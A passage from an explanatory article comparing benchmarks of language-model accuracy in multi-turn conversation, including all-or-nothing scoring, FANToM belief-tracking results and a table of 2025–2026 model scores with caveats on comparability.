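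GPT-5.5 had the best result of 22 model configurations, but its replies met every requirement in only 41.1% of cases. This is again an all-or-nothing score, though it applies to the requirements for one reply and not to the turns of a dialogue. The benchmark has 6,317 requirements, or about 30 per dialogue. If a reply had to meet 30 requirements and the errors were independent, a model that met each one 97% of the time would succeed on

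$$0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$$

of the dialogues. The real numbers range from 3 to 176 requirements, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 gets most details right.

Ye and colleagues also chose their dialogues from 1,340 candidates, partly for difficulty, so their review of real conversations is a better guide to how common such failures are. Of 1,354 problem conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, 47.5% involved one of the six kinds of failure the benchmark tests. Most of the others involved problems that can occur in a single exchange, such as invented facts or lack of expertise.

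### Keeping track of who knows what

FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, also uses an all-or-nothing score, but its questions are about other people's beliefs, not the model's own. The model reads a conversation in which somebody leaves, misses some information and perhaps returns. It then answers several questions about who knows what, and gets credit for the conversation only if all its answers are right.

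In 2023, the best model was GPT-4, with a strict score of 12.3%. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. With 174 sets, the 95% margin of error for GPT-5.5 is about seven points, too small to explain the 20-point gap between its score and the human score of 87.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the human score comes from the original study and the rerun used a language model to grade the answers.

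Scores on individual questions depend on the question format. Models did much better when choosing between two descriptions of one person's belief than when listing everyone who knew a fact, while people did about equally well on both. Leaving out one name makes a list wrong, and models often left out a person who had heard the information but never said so.

Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks the newcomer doesn't know about the tradition, but if he has mistaken her for Elena, he should think she knows about it.

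### The scores side by side

The table lists the main results for models from late 2025 and 2026. Each test has its own tasks and definition of success, so scores from different tests can't be used to rank models against each other.

| Model | Test and date | What the score counts | Full problem in one message | In conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | Problems solved | 91.1% | 48.5% |
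| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | Problems solved | 94.7% | 60.8% |
| Muse Spark | Scale AI, April 2026 | Final replies that pass one check | – | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scale AI, April 2026 | Final replies that pass one check | – | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Scale AI, April 2026 | Final replies that pass one check | – | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | Scale AI, April 2026 | Final replies that pass one check | – | 56.0% |
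| GPT-5.5 | Ye and colleagues, July 2026 | Final replies that meet every requirement | – | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | FANToM rerun, 2026 | Conversations with every question right | – | 67.4% |
| 5.6 Luna | Handa and Azad, September 2026 | Word overlap with the right answer | – | 5.4 points lower than in one message |

None of these scores measures dialogue accuracy. The first two rows and the last row report scores for the best attempt at a single problem, and MultiChallenge and Hy-MultiTurn grade only the last reply. FANToM's questions are about a finished conversation that the model did not take part in.

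None of these tests include the current flagship series, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. ChaosBench-Logic reports dialogue accuracy, but only for older models. For somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, the closest equivalent is the test in which users challenged correct answers eight times. That test measures how well a model withstands pressure, so a user who asks eight ordinary questions in a row could see a very different error rate.
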